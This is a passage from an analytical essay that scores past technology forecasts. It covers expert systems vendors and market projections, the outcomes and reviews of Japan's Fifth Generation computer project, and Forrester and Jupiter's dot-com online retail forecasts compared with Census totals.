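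With that caution, Harmon's figures allow another check on INPUT's forecast. INPUT expected spending on tools and AI languages to grow from $20 million to $230 million in five years. Steady growth at that rate would have brought it to about $141 million in 1989. Harmon put product income from tools, excluding languages, at $80.5 million that year, which would make INPUT's forecast about 1.8 times too high. But a new Ovum report gave figures about twice as large as Harmon's. Harmon thought Ovum had overlooked discounts and the effect of site licences, but if Ovum was right, INPUT's forecast for tools was close. Because these two well-informed sources differed by a factor of two on the previous year's sales, the forecast can't be judged much more precisely than that.

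After reviewing 1989, Harmon wrote that "the AI winter is over". He said that the weaker vendors had left the market or were failing, and that large companies were choosing standard tools. He expected the surviving vendors to have a good year in 1990 and better ones in 1991 and 1992. He thought Aion and AICorp would do best because their tools ran on mainframes, the large central computers on which big companies kept their data.

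He was right about 1990. In a Commerce Department survey covering 1989 to 1992, AI vendors as a group made a profit only in that year. Over the four years they lost about $11 million on sales of $224 million, and the department blamed much of the loss on "the collapse of the mainframe business". Customers were moving to networks of smaller computers, but the vendors Harmon had favoured were tied to mainframes. Aion and AICorp agreed to merge in June 1992.

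### More users, but losses for the sellers

The Commerce Department found that by about 1993, 70% to 80% of Fortune 500 companies were using AI "to varying degrees". This is a loose measure, because it covers all kinds of AI, including neural networks, and a company with one small diagnostic program counts as much as DEC.

Vendors' revenue also more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, growing by an average of at least 15% a year during what people in the field remember as the AI winter. But dozens of vendors opened and closed, and by 1993 only one had sales of more than $40 million. The department also looked at the accounts of four of the larger public companies, which together sold $473 million of products and services between 1988 and 1993 and lost $106 million, or 22 cents on every dollar of sales.

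Companies could benefit from expert systems without making the vendors rich because they did much of the work themselves. In-house projects made up almost two-thirds of the American AI market. The clearest examples of savings come from the military. DART, a program that scheduled the transport of American troops and supplies from Europe to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War, reportedly saved more than the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in 30 years. At a meeting of former expert systems executives and researchers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brian McCune recalled building a $1 million system for a client who later told him it had saved $500 million.

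Both accounts may be biased, because the department was arguing for more federal research money and McCune was describing his own work. Nobody has published the calculations behind the savings figures. Even if the true savings were a tenth as large, the users would still have gained far more than the sellers did.

### What went wrong with the technology

An expert system's rules go out of date. XCON had to cover DEC's whole range of parts, so new products required new rules. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff on its expert systems. They were probably still worth the expense, since even at $100,000 each they would have cost about $6 million a year, compared with claimed savings of $25 million or $40 million. But ten such people would have used up the whole saving at a company whose program saved $1 million a year.

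INPUT had warned in 1985 that maintenance might make some expert systems uneconomical, citing the skilled team that DEC already needed. It added that software for a few users could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for each workstation, and that there were too few knowledge engineers. INPUT listed all of these concerns under "negative growth factors" but still forecast growth of 50% a year.

Writing the rules in the first place was also harder than Feigenbaum had implied. At the 2018 meeting, he recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America about expert systems. The lab head replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

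The programs were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists brittleness, lack of common sense and inability to learn among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology. Mycin's rule about burns shows how brittleness could arise. A doctor would presumably ignore a burn that had healed ten years earlier, but a program can do so only if somebody has thought to write that condition into a rule. Making a program less brittle also made it more expensive, because each exception added to the rules that somebody had to maintain.

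Even a program that worked might not save much effort. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well did little to raise the doctor's overall productivity.

Lisp lets a program decide while it is running what kind of data it is handling. This is convenient for the programmer, but it made Lisp programs slow on the ordinary computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT therefore designed the Lisp machine, a computer with a processor specially suited to the language, and in 1980 some of them left to sell it. One of their companies, Lisp Machines Inc., sold about a dozen in its first year for $100,000 each. By the end of 1983 it had hand-built and sold only 23.

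Johnson calculated that a $100,000 workstation could pay for itself within a year, even after dividing enthusiasts' claims about programmers' productivity by 20. But ordinary processors improved every year, and their makers could spread the cost of development over far more customers. Once general-purpose workstations from Sun or Apollo could run Lisp fast enough, few buyers had a reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine that also connected poorly to their other computers. Johnson had already noted in 1984 that when companies developed a system on one machine and ran it on another, the second was virtually always an ordinary computer. A year later, INPUT advised vendors to make their software work on more than Lisp machines.

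Most of the software companies sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, and customers were supposed to add the knowledge. The best-known vendors were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, which had raised about $72 million between them by 1986. Feigenbaum, who co-founded two of the four, later said, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Phillips found that the vendors had badly underestimated how much help customers would need. Their tools came from top computer science departments, but a typical corporate computing department had nobody who knew Lisp and kept its data in systems that the tools could not easily reach. Vendors ended up doing the work as consultants, which is less profitable than selling copies of a program.

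Early sales were misleading. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company took in $1 million a month almost as soon as it started shipping its product, much of it thanks to federal money. He called this "an illusion because it was all early adopters". After trying the technology, many of them decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

At the Computer History Museum meeting, the participants still disagreed about what had caused the decline. Feigenbaum thought the companies had failed to attract first-rate managers. Douglas Lenat, who had advised Inference, thought the tools were too complicated, and remembered customers switching off most of the features. Harmon, who had declared 28 years earlier that the AI winter was over, now thought there had never been enough demand. He said the idea that every company should have several expert systems "hasn't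 panned out", and that the business model had been wrong from the beginning. The companies that sold cheap PC tools and mainframe tools had different kinds of managers and declined at about the same time, so poor management can't be the main explanation. Harmon's and Lenat's explanations are harder to separate, since simpler tools might have created more demand.

None of the four companies exists today. Logica, a British firm, bought Carnegie Group for $35 million in 1998. Inference moved into customer relations software, and another company bought it in 1999. Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

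### What survived in ordinary software

The technique lasted longer than the companies. According to Senator, Oracle and other database vendors built rule processing into their products, where it could work directly on companies' existing data. Some of the old expert systems vendors found a new market in "business rules", mostly among banks and government agencies. Their customers took policies from existing manuals, wrote them as if-then rules and had a program apply them. This avoided the hardest part of building an expert system, because the manuals already contained the knowledge. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules.

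Other programs survived by dropping the expert system or AI label. In 1990 Harmon recommended TaxCut, a tax program for home computers that used expert system techniques with hardly any mention of them. He wrote that no one buys a tax program just because it is an expert system. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program worked, they stopped calling it AI, which is where the thesis gets its title.

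This habit makes the technology look less successful than it was, but it does not make INPUT's forecast right. INPUT did predict that AI would merge into ordinary applications, but its $885 million figure was for spending on AI products and services, which does not include buying a database with some rule processing in it.

### Scores for each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
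| Capability | A few hundred rules can match a specialist (Feigenbaum) | Partial hit |
| Adoption | More than 1,000 small and barely 200 major American systems by 1988 (Johnson) | Hit, perhaps too low |
| Adoption | 2,000 systems at DuPont by 1990 (Mahler) | No score |
| Market size | $885 million in 1990 (INPUT) | Miss, at least twice too high |
| Timing | AI winter over by early 1990, with 1991 and 1992 better still (Harmon) | Miss |
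| Winners and returns | No AI start-up of 1984 will rise as Apple did (Johnson) | Hit |
| Wider effects | A major innovation on a par with the personal computer (Johnson) | Miss |

The capability claim is a partial hit because it was true of some narrow subjects. Besides Mycin, a University of Illinois program diagnosed soybean diseases more reliably than the leading expert who had helped set it up. But Feigenbaum made the claim about professionals in general, and much of their work never fitted into a few hundred rules.

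Johnson correctly predicted that none of the new AI companies would repeat Apple's climb from a garage to eleventh place among American computer companies in six years. He also said the big payoffs would have to wait until the 1990s, but the larger vendors were losing money then. His remarks on start-ups were sound advice for investors, although someone who read only his opening page might have bought shares in Teknowledge.

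The claim about a major innovation has no date, so a defender could say that it may still come true. It is fairer to compare expert systems with relational databases, a technology of the same period that stores information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a disputed idea, went through impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. As Communications of the ACM points out, they became standard for storing corporate data and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. No expert systems company came close to Oracle's success.

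## Japan's Fifth Generation project: promises, fears and results

The Japanese planners' goals for the Fifth Generation project should be judged separately from foreign predictions about its effects. The planners described a kind of computer they wanted to have by the early 1990s. Foreign writers, led by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, predicted that this computer would make Japan the leader of the world's information business.

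### The plan of 1981

A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo began work in 1979 and presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. JIPDEC, the government-backed organisation that had set up the committee, published an English summary the following March (JIPDEC 1982). Most of it describes what people would need from computers in the 1990s. The machines would understand speech, pictures and documents, converse in everyday language, and use stored specialist knowledge to give advice. Ideally, someone could describe a task in ordinary words and the computer would write the program. JIPDEC expected such systems to be "in wide use" in the 1990s.

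The exact wording of the project's most ambitious promise is uncertain. In JIPDEC's summary, the machines' intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes evidently the same sentence from the conference proceedings, but with "match" in place of "approach". Even a modest improvement could count as approaching human intelligence, but nothing built between the conference and the 2020s could match it.

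JIPDEC's summary gives no figures for any of these abilities, but the project did have a numerical target for its prototype. After ten years, ICOT was to have a machine with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. This target comes from an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre, which Kahaner (1993) reproduces in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Furukawa wrote the account after the results were known, so he had a reason to remember the target as a generous range. In about 1984, Gaines gave only the top figure of 1 billion as the speed the parallel machines should ultimately reach.

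Press reports of the time also said that the project would prepare a Japanese–English dictionary of 100,000 words for translation, with a target of 90% accuracy.

### How a parallel inference machine works

A logic program might contain the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother, along with the facts that Hanako is Yuki's mother and Michiko is Hanako's mother. A user could then ask who Yuki's grandmother is.

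1. The machine looks for a fact or rule that could answer the question and finds the grandmother rule.
2. The rule turns the question into two smaller ones: who is Yuki's mother, and who is that woman's mother?
3. The first fact answers the first of these: Hanako.
4. The second fact answers the other: Michiko.

Each successful match is one logical inference, so this answer took three. Gaines reports that ICOT wanted its first single-processor machine to make 30,000 inferences a second. A thousand of these working together with no lost time would have made 30 million. The prototype therefore needed many processors, each much faster than that.

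ICOT began with Prolog, a European language that works through possibilities one at a time. If one fact leads nowhere, Prolog goes back and tries the next. A parallel machine is meant to save time by giving different questions to different processors. This is difficult even in the grandmother example, because the processor looking for the second woman's mother cannot start until another has identified the woman as Hanako. Prolog had no way to express this kind of waiting, and Furukawa called its lack of concurrency a "serious problem".

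Kazunori Ueda, a researcher at ICOT, solved it with a new language called GHC. Each rule in GHC has a condition. A processor waits until it has enough information to check the condition, then commits to that rule and never goes back. This coordinates the processors, but it gives up Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives, which had been one of the attractions of logic programming, so programmers have to write any search themselves.

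ICOT built its main language, KL1, on GHC. One group of researchers could then design parallel hardware to run KL1 while another wrote software in it, including an operating system called PIMOS. Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement.

### What ICOT had by 1992

Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million, and that companies would match or perhaps double this. At the 1981 exchange rate of roughly ¥220 to the dollar, the government's planned share was nearly ¥100 billion. ICOT received ¥54.15 billion from the government, a little over half of that. Ishikawa converts this to $417 million, which is close to the planned dollar figure because the yen had risen. MITI paid the whole budget, which included no matching funds from companies, although they did lend their engineers.

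The staff grew roughly as planned. ICOT opened with 40 researchers and had about 200 by 1992, including some foreign visitors, according to Michard (1992). ICOT needed an eleventh year to finish and evaluate the prototype.

The project came closest to its targets in hardware. According to an evaluation that Feigenbaum later co-wrote, the parallel machines reached 150 million inferences per second, which it describes as "in the range planned". That is 50% above the bottom of Furukawa's range, but the target of 1 billion in Gaines's account is 6.7 times the speed reached, a log error of 0.82. The largest machine had about half of the planned 1,000 processors. The engineers also shrank the processor from more than ten circuit boards in the first single-processor machine to one in the final parallel machines.

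| Goal in the plan | What ICOT had by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | 150 million |
| 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine |
| Understanding speech and pictures | Not a focus of ICOT's research |
| Conversation in everyday language | DUALS, an experimental language-understanding system |
| Automatic translation between many languages | No system in use |
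| Specialist knowledge in practical use | Demonstrations in law, genetics and computer-aided design |
| Programs written from a description in ordinary language | Early research on generating programs by logic |
| Ability to run existing software | Machines that needed software written for them |

JIPDEC called the last goal only desirable, but it turned out to be important because customers would have had to abandon their existing programs to use ICOT's machines. Feigenbaum's evaluation found that ICOT had only demonstrated its applications and had not put any into service. The manufacturers became disenchanted because customers saw no stream of useful programs and because Prolog was outside the mainstream. At the 1981 conference, the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions had supported the project's aims, and his one criticism was that its planners did not seem to have consulted users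 enough.

The slow progress on language had causes beyond ICOT's choices. Another Japanese government project, led by Kyoto University, started work on machine translation in 1982. According to an account published by the United Nations University, the project's Japanese-to-English system later went into daily use on the abstracts of scientific papers, with a dictionary of 540,000 words. The computer took 25 seconds to translate an abstract, or about seven hours for a thousand, but outside companies needed about three weeks per thousand to edit the text before and after translation. The system was useful, since the whole process was more than twice as fast as human translation, but it still needed human editors even though its dictionary was five times as large as the one in the Fifth Generation plan.

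Furukawa also made a new forecast in 1993. He extended the trend in ICOT's machines and estimated that a large cabinet of processors could reach 1 billion inferences per second by 2000. That speed was the top of the original range, and reaching it in 2000 would be about eight years behind schedule.

### The reviewers of June 1992

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo in the first week of June 1992 and asked foreign scientists to assess them. Most of the reviewers were friends of the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) says the institute hoped to hear from leading researchers "who have cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project" and wanted to thank them for their support. Fuchi chaired the workshop, which was closed to outsiders. Ten of the 21 foreign participants gave ten-minute assessments, and two MITI officials spoke in the evening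 about the future of the technology.

Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, writes that the afternoon seemed to him like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials. The "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT going. Shapiro did not think the speakers had coordinated, and suggested that such uniform opinions might simply be sensible. He had a stake too, because one of the two achievements the speakers praised most was GHC, which Ueda had developed after ICOT studied two earlier languages. One was Shapiro's, and the other was co-designed by Keith Clark, who also spoke at the workshop.

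Several of the others had long connections with the project. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the 1981 proceedings edited by Moto-oka, lists Wolfgang Bibel and Philip Treleaven among the invited lecturers at the launch, along with Feigenbaum. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Bibel dates his contact with the project's leaders to 1979, when he found that he and Fuchi shared a vision of logic as a basis for all computing. He judged the project "an outstanding success". Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) describes the year he spent at ICOT on an American government grant. Alain Michard of the French institute INRIA, by contrast, had never dealt directly with ICOT before that week. But logic programming was not his field, so his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) concentrates on what ICOT should do with the results.

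Almost everyone who understood parallel logic programming in 1992 had worked with ICOT or competed with it, so it might have been impossible to find a panel that was better informed and more independent. The panel's praise for the research should count for less than praise from strangers would, but its criticisms should count for more because its members wanted the ministry to extend the project.

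The special-purpose hardware drew the most criticism. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought it mattered less in the long term than the software, and some called the size of the investment a mistake. Tick reports that most foreign researchers praised the vision of knowledge engineering but saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, point out that ICOT had followed a worldwide trend towards special machines for AI. Most of ICOT's software ran on those machines, so other researchers could not test or improve it. ICOT lent machines to other institutes, but the institutes made little use of them.

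Haridi and Sundström also thought that a fixed ten-year term had been bad for the science. ICOT had promised a working prototype, so it spent most of its last four years building what it had already designed. They would have preferred shorter stages, with new goals for each. This is a good argument about research, but a forecaster could prefer a fixed term, because the fixed date and speed make ICOT's hardware target one of the few claims from the period that anyone can score cleanly.

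The reviewers found it harder to excuse the project's weak industrial use. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had reached its technological goals but had neither proved logic programming superior nor got commercial products well under way, both of which supporters had expected. He blamed the short time left for applications and, more importantly, the fact that ICOT had developed them itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

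In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) conceded that some estimates for speech had been too ambitious, but argued that in 1982 there had been no alternative to logic. He valued the plan most of all, and thought it was still so relevant that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" would make it almost identical to the plan for Japan's next computing programme. The similarity also suggests that the planners had listed what anyone would want from a computer, and that little in the list depended on whether logic could provide it.

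### Failure or misunderstanding

On 5 June, during the conference, the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. According to the story, logic machines had seemed a wise choice in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction, so Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability. Fuchi complained that people who had once called the project reckless now blamed it for missing such grand goals.

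The trade press was harsher. Tech Monitor wrote that the manufacturers had built only one-off prototypes and that the software, which MITI was giving away, would be worth little unless somebody paid to convert it for ordinary machines. In 1993 MITI started and paid for a two-year follow-on project to move KL1 and PIMOS to computers running Unix, a widely used operating system, as several of the foreign reviewers had recommended.

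The project also produced 382 patents and 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, according to Tokyo Weekender, though these figures measure activity more than value. Tick considered the training of a generation of computer scientists a subtler success, and even the New York Times credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

Some historians have since objected to calling the project a failure. They point out that it was open to foreigners, free of military influence and not meant to produce commercial products, and that the idea of an economic threat came largely from American experts. Bibel had similarly argued in 1992 that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. He wrote that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure" at that point, because its economic impact was probably close to zero,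 but that economic impact was the wrong test for basic research.

The historians are right about the commercial threat, but the planners were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because a reader in 1982 could reasonably have taken their statements as promises. JIPDEC's summary lists speech, translation and conversation among the functions and objectives of Fifth Generation computers. JIPDEC also expected the machines to raise productivity in farming and services during the 1990s, which laboratory prototypes could not have done.

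### Should targets count as forecasts?

A target states what somebody will try to do. A research manager might sensibly choose one with a one-in-three chance of success, because an easy target wastes the team's ability. Counting every missed target as a bad forecast would therefore make ambitious programmes look worse than cautious ones. Furukawa said openly that the project had several risky goals, and Haridi and Sundström thought those goals had needed breakthroughs in many areas.

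The targets are still some evidence of what people believed. MITI had to defend its budget to the finance ministry every year, and it could hardly have done so for goals it thought impossible. Foreign governments also treated the targets as predictions when deciding how to respond.

If the eight goals in the table count as forecasts for 1992, the one for speed was right, the one for the number of processors was partly right, and the other six were wrong. The first two concerned hardware that ICOT controlled. The other six concerned abilities that nobody knew how to build, or the machine's usefulness to other people. Much of what the planners wanted arrived decades later than planned. Ordinary people now talk to computers and have them translate and write programs, but these systems use neural networks that learned from data.

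If targets don't count, most of the table gets no score. A few statements in JIPDEC's summary are still forecasts, because they say what the 1990s would be like rather than what a team should build:

- Fifth Generation computers would be in wide use. This is a miss.
- Hardware and software together would offer much better value for money. This is a hit, though an easy one.
- People would have portable, powerful computers. This is a hit too, thanks to ordinary laptops.
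- There would be multilingual translating machines. This is a partial hit, since pocket translators existed but mostly looked up stored words and phrases.

The planners do much better by this standard, with two hits, one partial hit and one miss. But the hits were about computing in general, and a planner who knew nothing about logic programming could have made them. The only statement that depended on the project itself was wrong. It therefore seems best to report both scores and keep the research targets out of any base rate for ordinary predictions.

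### The forecast that Japan would lead

There is no such doubt about Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who were predicting what somebody else's project would do. They wrote that even partial success would give Japan "distant leadership", and that Japanese factories would put so much knowledge into ordinary goods that Japan expected to dominate those markets too. McCarthy's review summarised the book as two main claims: knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s, and America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete.

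Feigenbaum and McCorduck had seen some evidence against their view. When they visited ICOT in August 1982, its 40 researchers shared a few small computers and some terminals to a larger one. Some of those researchers came from companies that expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had sent people only under pressure from MITI. Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe all this, but they treat it mainly as an obstacle for Fuchi to overcome, "the stuff of which legends are made". The companies' judgement probably deserved more weight, since they knew what their customers bought and would have had to sell the machines.

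Foreign journalists made the threat seem even larger. Gaines complained that much of the press had confused the Fifth Generation with a separate MITI project to build very fast machines for numerical calculation, which did compete with American supercomputers. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) still described a "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the American moon landing. The government actually spent less than half a billion dollars over 11 years.

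Predicting success was still defensible. Japanese companies had recently beaten American ones in cars and memory chips, and MITI had a reputation for choosing industries well. Anyone judging by that record would have given the project a good chance. But the record was a poor guide, because the earlier successes came from making established products better and more cheaply, while ICOT was trying to invent a product that nobody had yet asked for.

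### What the fear paid for

American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, in response to the Japanese project. Its most ambitious work was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Lenat thought this would take about 2,000 person-years. Communications of the ACM reports that MCC gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures seem more likely to describe the whole consortium, because 400 people working on Cyc could have completed 2,000 person-years in five years. MCC began to fall apart in 1994, and Cyc moved to a private company. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it never became the self-teaching system Lenat envisaged.

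DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983, tried to combine vision, language understanding and expert systems in military machines. DARPA abandoned the programme's best-known project, a self-driving cross-country vehicle, at the end of 1987 and later moved its money to high-performance numerical computing. Speech recognition went better, and some of the DARPA-funded research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later work.

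In Britain, the Alvey programme spent about £350 million from government and industry on joint research by companies and universities from 1983 until the late 1980s. It produced a good deal of research but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu bought most of ICL, the country's largest computer maker. The European Community's ESPRIT programme ran from 1984 to 1998 and helped make cross-border research normal in Europe, but the main European computer makers still lost money in the early 1990s and lost ground to American rivals.

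These programmes did not achieve their strategic aims, but some of the money went to research that might have been worth funding anyway, so the false alarm about Japan cost less than the total budgets suggest.

### Who led computing in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, when Japan was supposed to have its advantage, American companies had a bigger lead in most of the computer industry than they'd had ten years earlier. IBM was still the largest computer company. Most personal computers had Intel processors and ran Microsoft's software, and Oracle led in databases. Intel had overtaken Japan's NEC as the world's largest chip maker in 1992. Japan was strong in flat screens, laptops and game consoles, and Fujitsu was one of the largest computer companies in the world, but none of these strengths came from logic programming.

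The forecast about leadership was therefore clearly wrong. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said that partial success would be enough to bring that lead, and the project partly succeeded without bringing it.

The warning was that America would fall behind unless it responded. America did respond, but that probably doesn't explain why it stayed ahead. Its lead came mainly from cheap personal computers, standard processors and commercial software, not from technology produced by MCC or the Strategic Computing Initiative, and the companies responsible were already developing those products before 1983. ICOT's machines also failed to find customers in Japan, where an American research programme could hardly have reduced demand. Japan would probably not have gained a decisive advantage from them even if America had ignored the project.

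The claim that knowledge engineering would dominate computing was also wrong, given how small the AI market still was in 1993. Feigenbaum's claims about Japan's other industries had better support than those about its computer makers. In 1994, he told a scientific meeting that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and built them into their industrial operations, according to the Stanford University News Service. His example was Sekisui, which estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. But Sekisui was using the technology to run its own business, not selling it to the world.

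## The dot-com years: forecasts of online shopping and internet traffic

Forecasts of online shopping are easier to check than forecasts about expert systems, because the US Census Bureau has counted online retail sales every quarter since late 1999. The best-known forecasts came from two research firms, Forrester Research in Massachusetts and Jupiter Communications in New York. Tehan (2002), in *E-Commerce Statistics*, explained to the US Congress how such firms worked. Analysts interviewed advertisers and executives at the top websites, read annual reports, and toned down figures that looked too optimistic. They couldn't use the statistical methods that predict sales of petrol or Coca-Cola, because those methods need decades of data and most businesses had been online for only three or four years. Forrester's chief analyst of internet advertising admitted that a projection looks exact but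 is "just your opinion expressed numerically".

### Ten forecasts from two firms

The 1995 forecasts in the table come from the archive at Elon University, and those from 1997 and August 2000 come from Richtmyer (2000), *Online sales on the rise*. Forrester announced its other two forecasts in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* and *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*. Jupiter's last two appear in ClickZ's *E-Commerce Trudges Through Current Slowdown*. The actual figure for 1998 comes from the Census Bureau (2020), and the later ones are sums of the quarterly totals in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, which republishes the Census series.

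| Made | Firm | Forecast | Census total | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Forrester | $2.3 billion in 1998 | $5.0 billion | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| 1995 | Jupiter | $3.1 billion in 1998 | $5.0 billion | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| 1997 | Forrester | $7.2 billion in 2000 | $27.2 billion | 0.27 | −0.58 |
| 1997 | Jupiter | $15.6 billion in 2000 | $27.2 billion | 0.57 | −0.24 |
| 1999 | Forrester | $184 billion in 2004 | $70.3 billion | 2.62 | 0.42 |
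| August 2000 | Forrester | $143.8 billion in 2003 | $55.7 billion | 2.58 | 0.41 |
| August 2000 | Jupiter | $86.3 billion in 2003 | $55.7 billion | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| 2000 | Forrester | $269 billion in 2005 | $88.8 billion | 3.03 | 0.48 |
| Autumn 2000 | Jupiter | $118 billion in 2005 | $88.8 billion | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| 2001 | Jupiter | $104 billion in 2005 | $88.8 billion | 1.17 | 0.07 |

All five of Jupiter's forecasts came within a factor of two of the Census total, and none of Forrester's did. Forrester's forecast for 2005 missed by about as much as a forecast of no growth, which would have been too low by a factor of 3.3.

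Jupiter's 1995 forecast looks much better here than it does in Elon's archive, which gives the actual figure for 1998 as more than $13 billion. That figure must include much that the Census Bureau leaves out. The Register's *Lies, damn lies and…E-commerce revenue predictions* reports that in December 1998 the research firm eMarketer put the year's online retail sales at only $4.5 billion.

### What counts as an online sale

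The Census total leaves out travel, which was the largest category of consumer spending online. eMarketer's *eCommerce* (2001) adds $11.0 billion of online travel to the $27.3 billion of retail sales that the government first reported for 2000. Travel made up 29% of the combined $38.3 billion.

The Census Bureau also leaves out most of the value of auction sales between individuals. When someone sells a $100 camera to another person through an auction site, it counts the site's commission but not the $100. In ClickZ's list of monthly spending by category for March 2001, travel made up 36% of the total and auctions 12%, so almost half of the spending was in categories that the Census counts only in part or not at all.

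The research firms defined online sales differently. Jupiter left out travel, cars and prescription drugs, while Keenan Vision, which published the highest forecasts, included insurance and adult entertainment. In September 2001, eMarketer still found figures for 2000 ranging from $15.9 billion to $58.5 billion. Some were probably old forecasts that nobody had updated, but the spread shows that a forecast of "online sales" meant little without a definition.

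Forrester's figures include travel, which the Census total excludes, so the table overstates the error in its later forecasts. If travel kept its 29% share of online sales, the comparable total for 2005 was about $125 billion, and the $269 billion forecast was too high by a factor of 2.2 instead of three. Comparing growth avoids most of this problem. Forrester put sales in 2000 at $44.8 billion and expected them to grow sixfold in five years, but the Census total grew 3.3-fold, so by this measure the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8. The fairest estimate is probably a factor of about two. But including travel makes Forrester's 1997 forecast look worse, because it was then too low by a factor of more than five.

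Counting sales between businesses can change the answer far more than counting travel does. The Register's article was partly about a Forrester forecast that all internet commerce could reach $3.2 trillion in 2003, most of which would have been sales between companies. In 2001, eMarketer expected consumers to account for only 8.1% of American e-commerce by 2004. Anyone who took "e-commerce" in a headline to mean shopping could therefore be wrong by a factor of 12, even if the forecast was accurate.

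Forecasts of e-commerce between businesses are also harder to score, because the government counts orders over private computer networks as e-commerce, and many companies had such networks before the web existed. American manufacturers made $3.9 trillion of e-commerce shipments in 2019, according to the Census Bureau's *2019 E-Stats Report* (2021), about seven times that year's online retail sales. That figure therefore cannot be used to check a forecast that covered only orders through websites.

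### From too low to too high

All four forecasts from 1995 and 1997 were too low, and all five from 1999 and 2000 were too high. The average log error was −0.34 for the early forecasts and +0.32 for the later ones, so the typical forecast went from about half the actual figure to about twice the actual figure. Longer horizons don't explain this change, because the August 2000 forecasts were made three years ahead, as the early ones were.

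In August 2000 Forrester and Jupiter explained why their forecasts had been too low. Forrester's Christopher Kelley said that nobody in 1997 would have believed that computers would fall to $500 and that internet access would be free. Forrester also described a "retail growth spiral", in which more shoppers attracted more shops, which attracted more shoppers. Jupiter's Vipul Patel put more weight on advertising. He said internet companies had spent so heavily to attract customers that they had produced "an almost artificial jump" in online shopping, and he warned that this spending might not continue.

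Patel's explanation implied that growth would slow once the money ran out, while Kelley's spiral had no obvious end. Forrester had made the lowest forecast for 2000, and after being surprised, it made the higher forecast for 2003. Patel's warning was good, and Jupiter seems to have partly accounted for it, though its forecast for 2003 was still 55% too high.

Forrester forecast that online shopping would reach $184 billion in 2004, with the number of households shopping online rising from about 17 million to 49 million and each household's annual spending rising from $1,167 to $3,738. Forrester thought the number of households would then level off, so growth would increasingly depend on people buying more, especially routine purchases such as groceries. But in 2005, Americans bought only 0.6% of their groceries and pet food online, according to Jupiter figures cited in the Census Bureau's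 *Electronic Shopping and Mail-Order Houses*.

The same figure almost rules out the forecast in *Wired* that a fifth of Americans would be shopping remotely for groceries around 2005. The forecast could be true only if those people did just 3% or so of their grocery shopping online. A fifth of the country could have placed one small order a year, but Leyden and Schwartz surely meant more than that.

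Only some forecasts improved after the crash. Jupiter cut its figure for 2005 from $118 billion to $104 billion, which was only 17% above the Census total, and its estimate of $34 billion for 2001 almost exactly matched the later Census figure. But eMarketer's collection from September 2001 has eight forecasts for 2004, from Jupiter's $83 billion to Keenan Vision's $571 billion, and all eight were above the Census total of $70.3 billion. The median was about 2.5 times the Census total, or 1.8 times if that total is raised to allow for travel. Forrester still maintained its forecast that sales would reach $269 billion. Jupiter had already been the more cautious firm before the crash, and many of its competitors had not yet adjusted their forecasts.

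By 2008, Forrester's forecasts had improved too. In January of that year, it forecast that online retail sales, this time excluding travel, would reach $334.7 billion in 2012. The Census total was $227.5 billion, so the forecast was 47% too high. Most of the gap came from the starting figure, because Forrester's estimate of 2007 sales was already about a third higher than the Census figure. Its forecast of growth over the five years was only 12% too high, even though a severe recession began just as it was published.

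### How late the peak forecasts were

Online sales eventually reached all of these figures. The Census total first passed $184 billion in 2011, seven years after Forrester's date, and $269 billion in 2014, nine years late. Adjusting for inflation adds about another year to each delay. Sales passed Jupiter's forecast of $86.3 billion in 2005 instead of 2003, and its forecast of $104 billion in 2006 instead of 2005.

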